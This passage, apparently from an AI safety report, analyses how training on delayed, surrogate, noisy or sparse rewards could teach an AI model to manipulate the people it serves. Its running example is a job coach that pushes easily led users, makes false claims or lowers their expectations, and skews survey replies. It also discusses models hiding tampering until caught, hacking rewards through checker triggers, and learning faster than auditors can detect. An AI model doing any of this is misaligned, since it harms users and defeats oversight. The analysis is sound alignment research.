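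Businesses that want to keep customers face a similar problem. The survey *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (2022) reports that Netflix found it hard to link changes in its recommendations to whether customers stayed, partly because so many stayed anyway. Companies therefore often train on a surrogate outcome, an early signal used in place of the later result. Meta, for example, has used heart reactions to chatbot replies.

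Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* how Pinterest, an image-sharing service, chose its surrogates. They looked at people who had visited on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of these people visited on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. They searched about 1,000 candidate signals for behaviour on a single day that predicted this change. A useful signal had to appear during the visit or soon afterwards, and add to what the other signals predicted.

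Saving images and exploring a topic in depth met these conditions. Clicks did not. After the team adjusted for how much content people had seen, those who clicked more were less likely to return, although clicks had looked promising at first. Even with all the signals combined, the statistical model predicted only modestly well. Given one person who would become a regular visitor and one who would not, it ranked them correctly 65% to 70% of the time.

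Pinterest then rewarded its recommendation system for actions such as saves and downloads, and penalised it for images that people opened and left almost at once. In randomised tests, the new rewards increased both engagement and retention, and Pinterest now uses them in several parts of the service. Wang and colleagues note that part of their evidence for the surrogates is observational, and that a fixed surrogate can become outdated as people's interests change. Retention is also an imperfect measure of what is good for users, because an addictive service would have high retention too.

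A surrogate can be accurate on past data and still reward harmful steering. Suppose the job coach's company wants to predict which users will be in suitable work after two years, and finds that accepting an offer within a month is a good early sign. Among easily led users whom nobody has pushed, 40% accept an offer that quickly. Of these, 65% are in suitable work two years later, compared with 40% of the others, or 50% overall. The company therefore gives the coach a reward of 0.65 for each user who accepts within a month and 0.40 for each user who doesn't.

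Now the coach starts pushing, and quick acceptances among these users rise to 80%. The expected reward rises from 0.50 to 0.60, while the true two-year success rate falls to the 40% assumed earlier. Quick acceptance used to be a good sign because people accepted quickly when they had good offers. Pushing makes people accept poor offers quickly too, so quick acceptance no longer predicts success as it did. The surrogate reward for pushing is therefore +0.10, although its real effect is −0.10.

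The surrogate also keeps delay from slowing the learning, because the reward arrives within a month. The company could correct its prediction using data from people the coach had pushed, but it would have to wait two years for those data. Pinterest's team, by contrast, can check within weeks whether people return.

### Learning from events that have already happened

For some tasks, developers can train on real delayed outcomes without waiting or using a surrogate. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to forecast events in the news. They used 5,120 questions about events whose outcomes they knew before training began, and showed the model only articles published before a cutoff date. The outcomes had arrived days or weeks after that date.

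The model gives a probability p that the event will happen. Its reward is log(p) if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it didn't, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training reduced the model's average squared error by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179. It also roughly halved the gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

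The model can raise its reward only by forecasting better, not by steering events, because the events are already over. If it gives probability p to an event whose true probability is q, its expected reward is q × log(p) + (1 − q) × log(1 − p), which is highest when p equals q. A separate language model determined what had happened without seeing the forecasts, so the forecasts couldn't influence that judgment either.

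This protection would disappear if people acted on the forecasts before the events were decided. For example, if a job seeker has a 50% chance of getting a second offer, the best forecast is 50%, with an expected reward of about −0.69. If a pessimistic forecast leads her to stop applying and her chance falls to 10%, a forecast of 10% has an expected reward of about −0.33. The model would get a higher reward by discouraging her, and its forecast would still be accurate. Turtel and colleagues did not test training on forecasts that people were using.

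An archive of past outcomes is also less useful for training a model to give advice than to make forecasts. The model can make a new forecast about an old event, and the archive will still contain the right answer. But if it gives new advice to a past job seeker, the archive shows only what happened after the advice she received at the time. *Future-as-Label* shows that models can learn from real outcomes that arrive late, but it therefore provides little evidence about whether they would learn to steer people.

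### Correcting rewards when harm comes to light

Developers who use a surrogate can still take the real outcome into account by giving each conversation a provisional reward at once and revising it as more information arrives. The job coach might get credit when a user accepts an offer and lose it if the user is out of work two years later. Training can continue in the meantime, and the revised rewards should make the model better at long-range planning. They would also reward it for considering consequences months or years away, even if each conversation lasted only an hour.

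Carlsmith considers training that rewards an action according to its consequences over the following month. Such training would penalise a model for ignoring anything that affected its reward within that month. A model that cared only about reward would have a reason to support an attempt to take control of the scoring process, if the attempt would increase its reward within the month. Training couldn't directly reward the model for caring about anything later, and would usually penalise it for giving up reward within the month for a more distant goal. Similarly, the job coach with a six-month survey isn't penalised if a user's job ends in the seventh month.

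Carlsmith suspects that longer periods make more distant goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets more practice reasoning about the future. He describes part of this intuition as hazy and offers no experimental evidence for it.

Some alignment researchers think late corrections can be dangerous. Suppose a company rewards a model for writing software that seems to work well in the first hour. The model learns to hide faults and suppress complaints. Weeks later, the company finds out by talking to users, marks those cases as failures and trains on them. The model may learn to stop tampering, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that the company would eventually discover. Either change would remove every case of tampering the company knows about.

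Training could select for long-term goals without changing any model's goals. If 5% of candidate models had long-term goals and 95% had short-term ones, the short-term models would take quick opportunities to tamper and get caught. Penalising them would favour the 5%, which could behave well for as long as anyone was checking.

A simpler version of this selection can occur without long-term goals. The 40% success rate of pushed job seekers after two years could be an average across two kinds of pushing. In two-thirds of cases, the coach might falsely say that second offers almost never come, and 30% of those users are in suitable work two years later. In the other third, it might gradually lower the user's idea of suitable work, and 60% say they are in suitable work. Pushing as a whole would then appear to reduce success, since 50% of users left alone succeed. But compared with that 50%,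 the false claims lower the success rate by 20 percentage points, while lowering expectations raises it by 10. Training on the later survey would therefore discourage the false claims but reward the slower manipulation.

When Williams and colleagues trained a booking assistant with a filter, it similarly switched from lying to subtle discouragement. No one has shown such a switch when the harm is discovered months later.

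Critics of the selection argument reply that a model would have to hide its tampering extraordinarily well, because some of the damage would come to light and a business that lost money from it would have good reason to investigate. They compare such a model to a dishonest employee, whose employer bears much of the loss, rather than to pollution, which harms others. Defenders answer that any problem common enough to hurt profits may also be easy to train away. Competing companies would each remove the failures they could see, and none would have a strong reason to check whether the underlying behaviour had gone too.

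Another reply is that companies will divide the work among several models, give each a simple measure of success that people can understand, and have some check the others. Defenders answer that the checking models are trained on rewards too. A model rewarded for finding serious faults might exaggerate them, and people with less expertise than the models would have to decide which one was right. If the company penalised checkers for mistakes it discovered later, the original problem of training on delayed outcomes would return.

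How well a business's own interests protect users depends on who bears the loss. A company that runs faulty software soon bears the loss itself. But when a job seeker takes a poor offer and never learns that a better one was likely, she bears the loss, and the company that advised her has a satisfied user and no complaint to investigate.

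## Noisy and sparse outcomes

Whether a job seeker is in suitable work after six months depends on more than the coach's advice. Employers open and close, people fall ill, and some users never answer the survey. If this noise is unrelated to the coach's behaviour, steering earns the same average reward as before, but the coach needs more cases to learn it. If the noise depends on what the coach does, harmful steering can be scored as a success.

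### The same payoff from more cases

Suppose a faulty database adds 0.5 to a random half of the recorded rewards and subtracts 0.5 from the rest. The errors average zero, so the coach's average reward from easily led users is still 0.70 when it pushes them and 0.50 when it doesn't, and the gain from pushing is still 0.20. But each reward is now weaker evidence about whether pushing worked.

A standard formula gives the number of people needed to detect a difference between two groups, here users whom the coach pushes and users whom it leaves alone:

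n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / effect²

- The 2 is there because luck affects the averages of both groups.
- The 1.96 limits false alarms. If pushing made no difference, the comparison would wrongly show one 5% of the time.
- The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is really there.
- The variance measures how widely individual results spread around their average. For a yes-or-no result with probability p, it is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%.
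- The effect is the difference to detect. Because the formula squares it, an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

For easily led users, the formula gives 2 × 2.8² × 0.25 / 0.20², or 98 people per group. (The variance among pushed users is slightly lower, at 0.21, and using it would reduce the number to about 90.) The database errors add 0.25 to the variance, which doubles the group size from 98 to 196.

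Errors in a yes-or-no survey work a little differently. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) shows that flipping a result with probability p multiplies the expected difference by 1 − 2p. If the survey flips 10% of answers, the payoff from steering shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16, and the company needs 153 people per group. If it flips 30%, the payoff is 0.08 and the company needs about 613 per group. The payoff stays positive until half of the answers are wrong, when the survey contains no information and no number of users would be enough.

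Each reward moves the policy slightly, whether or not the effect of steering is statistically significant, and the effects of luck partly cancel over many cases. The formula is therefore a rough guide to when the effect of steering stands out from chance. Before that point, the policy could drift towards steering or away from it.

### Why a model may learn before an auditor notices

If 2% of users are easily led, the coach needs about 4,900 users per group to encounter 98 of them. An auditor who sees only the overall success rate has to detect a rise of 0.4 percentage points, which requires 2 × 2.8² × 0.25 / 0.004² = 245,000 users per group, or 50 times as many.

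If a share s of users is easily led, the model needs 98/s users per group and the auditor needs 98/s². The auditor therefore needs 1/s times as many users as the model, or 10 times as many when the share is 10%.

If each six-month round had 10,000 users, one round would supply enough users for both of the model's groups. The auditor would need 490,000 users, which would take 49 rounds, or more than 24 years.

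This comparison assumes that the model can recognise easily led users, as it did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues with a 2% minority. A less reliable cue would narrow the gap. Suppose the coach can identify only a group in which half the people are easily led and pushing has no effect on the rest. The effect in that group is 0.10, so each side of the comparison needs 392 group members, who would be found among 9,800 users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on the average rater. Such a model has the same disadvantage as the auditor.

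The calculation also assumes that the coach pushes about half of the easily led users. A model that starts out pushing almost nobody would produce pushed cases much more slowly.

An auditor who can recognise the same people needs only 4,900 users per group, of whom 98 are easily led. An auditor who has to search for the right cue could test 100 possible cues and divide the significance threshold for each test by 100, so that the overall risk of a false alarm doesn't rise. This raises the critical value from 1.96 to about 3.48, and the number of users needed per group to about 11,700, of whom about 233 are easily led. That is still 21 times fewer than the overall average requires. But the search only works if the right cue is among the 100, and it may be hard to guess. In one of the experiments by Williams and colleagues, it was the user's favourite colour.

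### When few people reply

Suppose only 5% of users answer the job survey, and that whether they reply doesn't depend on how things turned out. A round of 10,000 users then yields 500 replies, about 10 of them from easily led people. The coach needs 98,000 users per group to get 98 replies from such people.

Some training methods lose further information when successes are rare. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training models to reason, generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of unreliable rewards, notes that the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all receive the same reward. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, about 92% of groups of eight contain no successes.

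Developers with few labels can train a reward model on the labeled cases and use it to score the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with heart reactions, which users gave to only about one chatbot message in a thousand. The team trained a reward model on a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough positive cases to learn from. The model could then score replies that no user had reacted to.

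Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even an appropriate one. The reward model learned this bias from the labels and sometimes penalised valid refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias. They also warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay with a service, can be much harder to model.

A reward model doesn't add information about people who never replied. If the job coach's company trained one on its 500 results, its scores for all 200 easily led users would rest largely on about 10 replies. If the coach had pushed all 10 people and pushing made no difference, there would still be a 17% chance that at least seven of them said yes. The reward model could learn this chance result as a pattern and reward pushing in every later conversation, a consistent error that the coach could exploit.

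### When silence depends on the advice

People who regret following the coach's advice may be less willing to answer its survey. Suppose, as in the previous section's example, that after two years 50% of the easily led users the coach left alone are in suitable work, compared with 40% of those it pushed. Suppose also that most users have a 60% chance of replying, but pushed users who are not in suitable work have only a 20% chance, because they are embarrassed or no longer trust the service.

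Of 1,000 pushed users, 400 are in suitable work and 600 are not. The company hears back from 240 of the 400 and 120 of the 600, so it sees a success rate of 240 out of 360, or 67%. Among users left alone, it sees a rate of 50%, which is correct. Pushing therefore appears to raise the success rate by 17 points, when it actually lowers it by 10. In this example, pushing looks better than leaving users alone whenever fewer than 40% of the badly placed pushed users reply.

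People the coach persuaded may also report satisfaction that they would later withdraw. Suppose everyone replies, but 30% of the badly placed pushed users still believe the coach and say that their work is suitable. The company then counts 580 successes per 1,000 pushed users instead of 400. The table shows each problem separately and both together.

| Survey replies | Success rate if left alone | Success rate if pushed | Apparent effect of pushing |
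|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone replies accurately | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| Badly placed pushed users reply less often | 50% | 67% | +17 points |
| Some badly placed pushed users say yes | 50% | 58% | +8 points |
| Both problems occur | 50% | 81% | +31 points |

In the last row, the persuaded users reply as often as satisfied ones, and the other badly placed users rarely reply. These reply rates are invented. To learn the real ones, a company would have to trace people who didn't reply. A larger survey of 245,000 people per group would only make the company more confident in its mistaken conclusion that pushing worked.

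The company could count every missing reply as a failure, much as Meta's team labelled every message without a heart as a negative example. In the case where harmed users stop replying, this gives a success rate of 24% for pushed users and 30% for the others, so pushing correctly looks worse. But training would then reward the coach for getting satisfied users to reply. If it made them feel obliged to, and 80% of pushed users in suitable work replied instead of 60%, the pushed group would score 32% and pushing would look better again, although it had helped nobody find work.

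### Training with random errors

Researchers have tested unreliable rewards mainly in maths and programming, where software can compare a response with an answer key or run the model's code against tests. Training on the results of these checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Experimenters can corrupt the rewards during training and still use an accurate checker to measure what the model learned.

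*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect of random checker errors in a simplified model of GRPO. It defines J as the probability that the checker accepts a right answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. In this model, any J above zero moves the policy towards right answers, though more slowly when J is small. At zero, training has no consistent direction however many samples it uses, and below zero it favours wrong answers. Flipping 10% of results makes J equal to 0.8, and it reduced the benefit of steering by the same factor.

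When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks, learning reversed at the point they had predicted. Slower learning still lowered scores within a limited run. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors involved rejecting correct programs and 14.6 when most involved accepting incorrect ones.

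Plesner and colleagues found much smaller losses in some conditions. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems. Each time a problem came up, they inverted the test results for all of its answers with a set probability. Training without inversions raised the model's score on 90 separate problems from 0.487 to 0.890. Compared with that score, the average loss was under one point with up to 20% of results inverted and two points with 30%, so the model still kept about 95% of its improvement at 30%. Performance fell sharply when 40% or more were inverted. Results varied between runs, and the uncertainty range at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

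Errors in individual answers lowered scores more than inverting whole groups did. When the team inverted 10% of answers individually, the best score averaged 0.864, against 0.900 for clean training, though only two runs used this kind of error. Inverting a whole group reverses every comparison in it and leaves other groups intact, while individual errors mix right and wrong signals within a group. Mistakes in a survey of individual job seekers are closer to individual errors.

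Tolerance of incorrect rewards also varies between models and tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a maths test, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) similarly found that Qwen tolerated up to 70% corrupted labels in maths and science but did worse on graph problems with 50% corrupted.

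This robustness is useful to a developer training a maths model, but discouraging for anyone relying on noisy outcomes to prevent steering. If pushing does raise the measured reward, random mistakes in the survey probably won't stop a model from learning to push, provided there are enough cases.

Training on purely random rewards can also change a model. Shao and colleagues, in an experiment discussed by Gupta and Joshi, found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a common maths test, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gain from random rewards mainly to the model having already seen test problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains.

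That may not be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two saved versions of the OLMo-2 model received identical answers and identical random rewards, yet training affected them differently. So what a model learns from noise depends partly on the model. If the job coach became pushier after training on very noisy results, the company would need to train another copy on random rewards and compare the two before concluding that pushing had led to better results.

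### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the claim that training can cope with very bad data. They examined a set of supposedly wrong maths answers from earlier research and found that at least 16% were right. After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B entirely on wrong answers, and its accuracy was 8 to 10 points lower than with clean data. With 10% wrong answers, accuracy was 1.5 points lower.

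Unlike random flips, these errors don't cancel out with repetition, because a wrong answer key is wrong every time the question comes up. The wrong answers also came from the model's own attempts, so training rewarded mistakes the model was already inclined to make. Zhu and Kang found a similar problem with human errors. They corrected a set of 600 examples of questions translated into database queries, 62% of which contained mistakes. Across five models, accuracy was 5% to 12% lower after training on the uncorrected examples than on the corrected ones.

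Feedback errors can do much more damage when a model can trigger them at will. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals. They altered an accurate checker so that it also rewarded any response containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 85.6% with the accurate checker, levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", because the model learned to write fake code and make up the result. Random errors mostly just delayed learning, even at a rate of 50%.

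Egashira and colleagues also found that the checker's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome of training. A checker could make very few mistakes at first and still ruin the training, because the model learned to trigger those mistakes. The job survey could fail in the same way. Suppose the starting coach pushes 0.1% of easily led users, and 18% of those it pushes wrongly report suitable work, as in the third row of the table. Among a million users, that produces about four false successes, which a check of the survey's accuracy would probably miss. If the coach learned to push every easily led user, there would be 3,600 false successes.

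In the arithmetic task, the model didn't learn to exploit the trigger word when it earned a reward only half the time, because using the word gave too little advantage. This reassuring result may not carry over to coaching. Honest coaching succeeds with only half of the easily led users, so a trick that works 58% of the time could still earn more reward. Unreliable tricks are probably a greater danger in tasks where good work often goes unrewarded.

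### From checkable answers to people

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. This probably applies to feedback from people too, since it follows from how reinforcement learning works. The noise levels that models tolerated are much less likely to apply. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The survey also covered only rewards that software computes.

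An experimenter can check the reward for a maths problem against the right answer. A company that asks people whether their work suits them has no right answer to check against, especially if its coach has changed what they consider suitable. It may be unable to tell whether the survey's errors are random or caused by the coach.

The effects in these experiments were also large. Clean training raised the score in Plesner and colleagues' experiment by about 40 percentage points. If the variance is the same, the sample-size formula implies that detecting the 0.4-point average effect of steering would take 10,000 times as many cases as detecting a 40-point effect, while detecting the 20-point effect among easily led users would take only four times as many. Evidence that models learn despite noise is therefore most relevant to a coach that can tell which users are easily led.

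## Working out which message caused the outcome

Suppose a user has ten conversations with the job coach before the survey. Her single yes or no doesn't show which conversation, if any, made the difference. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. The simplest training methods give every message the same credit, which makes a trick used in only one conversation very hard to learn. Equal credit is much less of an obstacle to learning a habit that appears in all ten, such as flattery or discouragement.

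### One reward for every message

The basic policy-gradient rule, known as REINFORCE, adjusts the model after each user like this:

change to the model ∝ (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

- R is the final reward, here 1 for a yes and 0 for anything else.
- b is the baseline, usually the average reward.
- π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy writes message aₜ after seeing everything in sₜ.
- ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to change the model's internal numbers to make that message more likely, and Σ adds these directions up over all the messages.

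If 60% of users say yes, the baseline b is 0.6. A yes multiplies every message's adjustment by +0.4, and a no multiplies it by −0.6. After a yes, the coach's good advice about a CV, its small talk and its false claim about second offers all become more likely. Over many users, the small talk is followed by a no about 40% of the time, the same as the overall rate, so its adjustments cancel out. A message that makes a yes more likely gains slightly more than it loses. The baseline doesn't change the average adjustment, but a well-chosen one makes the adjustments less noisy.

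*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, explains that GRPO works in much the same way, using the group's average as the baseline and giving every word in an attempt the same credit. This works reasonably well for a single answer to a maths problem, but badly for software agents that take 100 steps, because a trivial formatting step gets as much credit as the choice that decided the task.

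### Ten conversations and a 20-point effect

For easily led users, steering raises the chance of a yes from 50% to 70%. Suppose this takes ten conversations, each adding 2 percentage points. To learn whether pushing in the fourth conversation helps, training has to detect a 2-point difference in an outcome that everything else in the user's life also affects. The formula from the previous section gives 2 × 2.8² × 0.25 / 0.02², or 9,800 easily led users per group. This is 100 times the 98 needed to detect the full 20-point effect, because the effect is a tenth as large and the formula divides by its square.

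A coach that pushes some users in all ten conversations and others in none keeps the full 20-point difference. A coach that decides separately in each conversation whether to push falls in between. Each user then provides ten small comparisons, which training can pool if the same internal numbers cause the pushing each time.

| How the coach's pushing varies | Easily led users needed in total | Six-month rounds with 10,000 users |
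|---|---|---|
| In one particular conversation | 19,600 | 98 |
| Afresh in each conversation, with the results pooled | 1,960 | About 10 |
| In all ten conversations or in none | 196 | 1 |

As before, 2% of users are easily led, so each round includes 200 of them. Learning the isolated trick would take 49 years. A coach that can see its earlier conversations is probably closer to the last row, because it responds partly to its own past tone.

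The gap grows with the number of steps. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one. Because the sample-size formula squares this ratio, 100 turns would require roughly 10,000 times as many cases.

The example assumes that the conversations matter equally and that their effects add up. If the whole effect came from the conversation on the night before a user had to answer an offer, a trick used only then would be as easy to learn as the habit, as long as the coach could recognise the moment. Tricks that work only in combination would be harder to learn, because if the coach tried each of two tricks independently with 1% of users, only 0.01% would experience both. As before, the coach must also confine its habit to easily led users.

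Coarse credit can also reinforce harmful behaviour that occurs alongside useful behaviour. Suppose a confident style produces both better CV advice, which raises the chance of a yes by 10 percentage points, and more pressure, which lowers it by 2. The survey reflects only the net gain of 8 points, so training strengthens the whole style, including the pressure, until the model learns to give the better advice without it.

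None of this favours steering over honesty in itself, since a coach that is always careful gets full credit for being careful. Some evidence suggests that coarse credit favours repetition. Zhang describes an experiment in which agents trained with one reward per episode became repetitive, apparently because the signal was too noisy to distinguish productive actions from redundant ones. Nobody appears to have tested the prediction about habits of steering. The unstable ten-step conversations that Williams and colleagues tried don't test it, because each reply still had its own rating.

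### Delayed consequences in a simulated business

SMB Bench, a simulated produce wholesaler built by Bansal and colleagues, tests whether a model can trace delayed effects by reading records, without further training. Each morning, the model starts with the company's database and its own notes. It orders stock and can protect customers against shortages by having missing items bought locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. If an unprotected customer's deliveries are 10% short for three weeks, the business loses two-thirds of that customer's later orders.

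The team examined 323 quarters, run by nine frontier models, in which customers reacted this way. In 69 of them (21.4%), the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own shortfalls. In 12 (3.7%), it wrote this and also protected all six customers within three mornings. xAI's Grok 4.7 wrote this in 26 runs but never protected all six customers that quickly. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the falling orders to outside demand on day 33 and didn't turn on protection until day 71.

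The 3.7% excludes protection that a model set up at the start. By day 14, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had protected everything its customers ordered and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had protected 93.5% of it, so these models had little left to correct. Bansal and colleagues therefore also ran the same businesses with customers who didn't react to shortages. From day 14 to day 88, none of the nine models increased protection reliably more when customers reacted than when they didn't.

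The team then trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by replay. They restored an archived business to a morning between day 60 and day 85 and had the model finish the quarter four times, with the same future chance events each time. A continuation scored 1 if it made more profit than the archived run and 0 otherwise. Its credit was its score minus the group's average, divided by that average. If only one of the four scored 1, it got a credit of +3 and the others got −1 each. If all four had the same score, the model learned nothing from them.

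Restoring the business removed the earlier part of the quarter from the comparison. But each continuation's credit still applied to everything the model wrote over the remaining 5 to 30 mornings, so the method didn't isolate the effect of individual orders.

Bansal and colleagues tested the result on a business the model hadn't seen, running 12 quarters with the trained model and 12 with the untrained one. The trained model withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times per quarter, compared with 5.8 for the untrained model, and had one quarter with losses above $10,000, compared with three. The models recognised the effects of empty shelves in their reasoning about equally often (85.6% after training and 84.7% before). Both were instructed to protect all customers from the first day. Training seems to have made the model follow that rule more steadily, which fits the expectation that coarse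 credit strengthens consistent behaviour.

The effect on profit is uncertain. The trained model's profit was $1,489 per quarter higher, with a standard error of $1,133, so the 95% range runs from about $730 lower to $3,710 higher. It still lost $4,495 per quarter on average. It protected customers without keeping enough stock, and spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra.

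The benchmark therefore provides evidence that current models often miss the delayed effects of their actions, and some evidence that replay makes their behaviour steadier. It provides very little evidence about manipulation, because the customers follow fixed rules and the model can't talk to them. A model could overlook falling vegetable orders and still be good at manipulating people, for example by talking an anxious man into signing a contract.

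### Finer credit for helping and steering

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers, most of which propose ways to assign credit more precisely. These methods identify what raised the reward. Unless the reward differs between helping users and manipulating them, more precise credit assignment makes both easier to learn.

**Learned value estimates** predict the final reward from the conversation so far. A message's credit is the change in the prediction, so a message that raises the predicted chance of a yes from 50% to 58% gets 0.08. This can greatly reduce the data needed. A final yes or no has a variance of about 0.25. If the prediction typically moves by 5 percentage points during a conversation, the variance of that change is 0.0025, and detecting a 2-point effect takes 98 users per group instead of 9,800. An accurate estimate could therefore offset all the extra data needed when the effect is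 spread over ten conversations.

The value estimate would also credit messages that steer the user. When the anxious man stops mentioning other applications, his predicted chance of a yes goes up, and the message that wore him down gets the credit. Because the estimate would assign this credit months before the survey, it would be a surrogate outcome, and it could stop predicting the survey result once the coach changes how people behave. The main obstacle is accuracy. Zhang notes that good value estimates are notoriously hard to train for language models, and the coach's estimate would have to be trained on the same few survey results.

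**Hindsight credit** measures how much more likely each earlier action becomes once the outcome is known. If the coach pushes in half of its conversations with easily led users, deciding separately for each one, 50.8% of the users who later say yes were pushed in the fourth conversation, compared with 50% of all these users. Knowing the outcome doesn't make such a small difference easier to detect. If the coach instead pushes half of these users in every conversation and never pushes the rest, 58.3% of those who say yes were pushed.

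*Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used hindsight to train persuasion directly. A language model read finished dialogues and, knowing how the other person had responded, suggested better replies. A second model, trained on the original dialogues, wrote the rest of each changed conversation. The method then estimated the value of the replies to find those that led to higher rewards. In one task, the agent asked people to give up to $2 to the charity Save the Children. It raised an average of $0.57 per conversation in a study with 15 people, while the best alternative raised $0.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With simulated users, the figures were $0.85 and $0.64.

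In one published dialogue, a parent says she has her own children to worry about, and the agent replies that it has children too. A reward based on donations gives a false claim like this the same credit as a sound argument that raises the same amount.

**Step-by-step rewards** score each message separately, and their effect on steering depends on where the scores come from. In maths, developers can score a step by generating several continuations and counting how many reach the right answer. The same method in coaching would reward any message that led to more yeses. If a judge instead scored each message for honesty, a manipulative message could lose reward even when it worked, but only if the judge detected the manipulation. The filter in the booking experiment often missed subtle pressure.

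How the scores are combined also matters. If nine messages score 0.9 and a manipulative one scores 0.1, the average is still 0.82. Zhang describes a method called PURE that uses the lowest of the scores still to come, so good steps can't make up for a bad one.

Bansal and colleagues found a different problem when they first tried scoring single decisions. Their model's scores for daily onion orders improved while the business's 90-day profit fell, because products shared delivery fees, storage and cash. Similarly, a coach's individual messages could score well while the conversations as a whole led the user away from the career she wanted.

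The clearest way to work out which message caused an outcome is replay, in which a developer restores the same moment, tries two different messages and compares what follows. Zhang shows that the average difference in outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the message's effect, provided that both versions start from the same full state and continue under the same conditions. Replay would isolate the effect of a manipulative message as precisely as that of a helpful one. But a company can't restore a real job seeker to an earlier state, so it would have to replay a model of her instead.

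### How simulated people come back in

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) made this substitution for helpful conversations. It scored each reply by simulating several ways the conversation might continue and averaging the rewards. GPT-4o-mini played the user, because running every continuation with real people would be "costly and impractical". In a study with 201 people, the resulting assistant increased user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time users spent by 10.4%. Credit assigned using a simulated user can therefore be useful for training an assistant that real people will use.

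The simulations in this method's main tests looked up to three turns ahead. The job coach would need a simulation of six months, including the user's other advisers, employers' decisions and her changing idea of suitable work. If simulated users gave in to a push 5 percentage points more often than real ones, the error would be larger than the 2-point effect of a conversation. Running more simulations wouldn't remove this error, because they would all contain it.

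Suh and colleagues describe the user as the part of the training environment that determines what happens after each reply. Only their more realistic simulator, trained on human conversations, produced an assistant that real people preferred. On a benchmark of real requests, its advantage was largest in creative writing, role-play and editing (10 to 13 percentage points), and there was no detectable advantage in maths or coding. Coaching is more like the open-ended tasks, so training an assistant to coach probably depends heavily on how well the simulator matches people.

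Simulators trained on human data can also improve. When Suh and colleagues increased the size of their simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters, the trained assistant's win rate against the original rose from 67.9% to 75.0% on the same benchmark. A company with years of coaching records might therefore build a fairly accurate model of its users. If that model also captured how users respond to pressure, a coach trained with it would learn to steer real people more effectively.

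Even a company that rewards only real survey results may use simulated reactions to decide which messages to credit for them. What the model learns about individual conversations would then have the same problems as in the earlier experiments.

### What a model might work out by reasoning

A capable model may not need training to isolate each cause. In one SMB Bench run, Gemini 4 Argon protected two of six customers on day 2. By day 10, orders from the four unprotected customers had roughly halved, while the two protected customers were ordering as before. The model noted the comparison and protected the remaining four that morning. It drew a sensible causal conclusion from six customers, far fewer cases than the policy-gradient rule would need.

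The wholesaler's customers made this easy because they reacted strongly and by the same rule. Job seekers vary much more, and the coach would see their survey results only if the company gave it access. Such reasoning can also fail. In both versions of one business, Grok 4.7 concluded that it had no evidence that shortfalls reduced later orders. Customers reacted to shortfalls in only one version, and there its unprotected customers' orders fell to between 11% and 20% of normal.

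To steer users, a model may not need to discover what causes the outcome, because its training text already describes how flattery, scarcity and repeated discouragement affect people. A coach that had learned or could infer what the survey rewarded could use a different tactic in each conversation to get a yes. Training would give each tactic only weak credit, but it could reinforce the shared aim across all ten conversations. In the example, that would reduce the number of users needed per group from 9,800 back to about 98.

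This is only a possibility. The SMB Bench results give some reason to doubt that current models would pursue such an aim consistently. In most runs, the model never connected falling orders with its own decisions, and when it did, it rarely acted at once. But the results also suggest that training can make a model more consistent without improving its understanding, and a coach that already knew how to pressure people might need only to become more consistent.

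### Tracing the cause from outside

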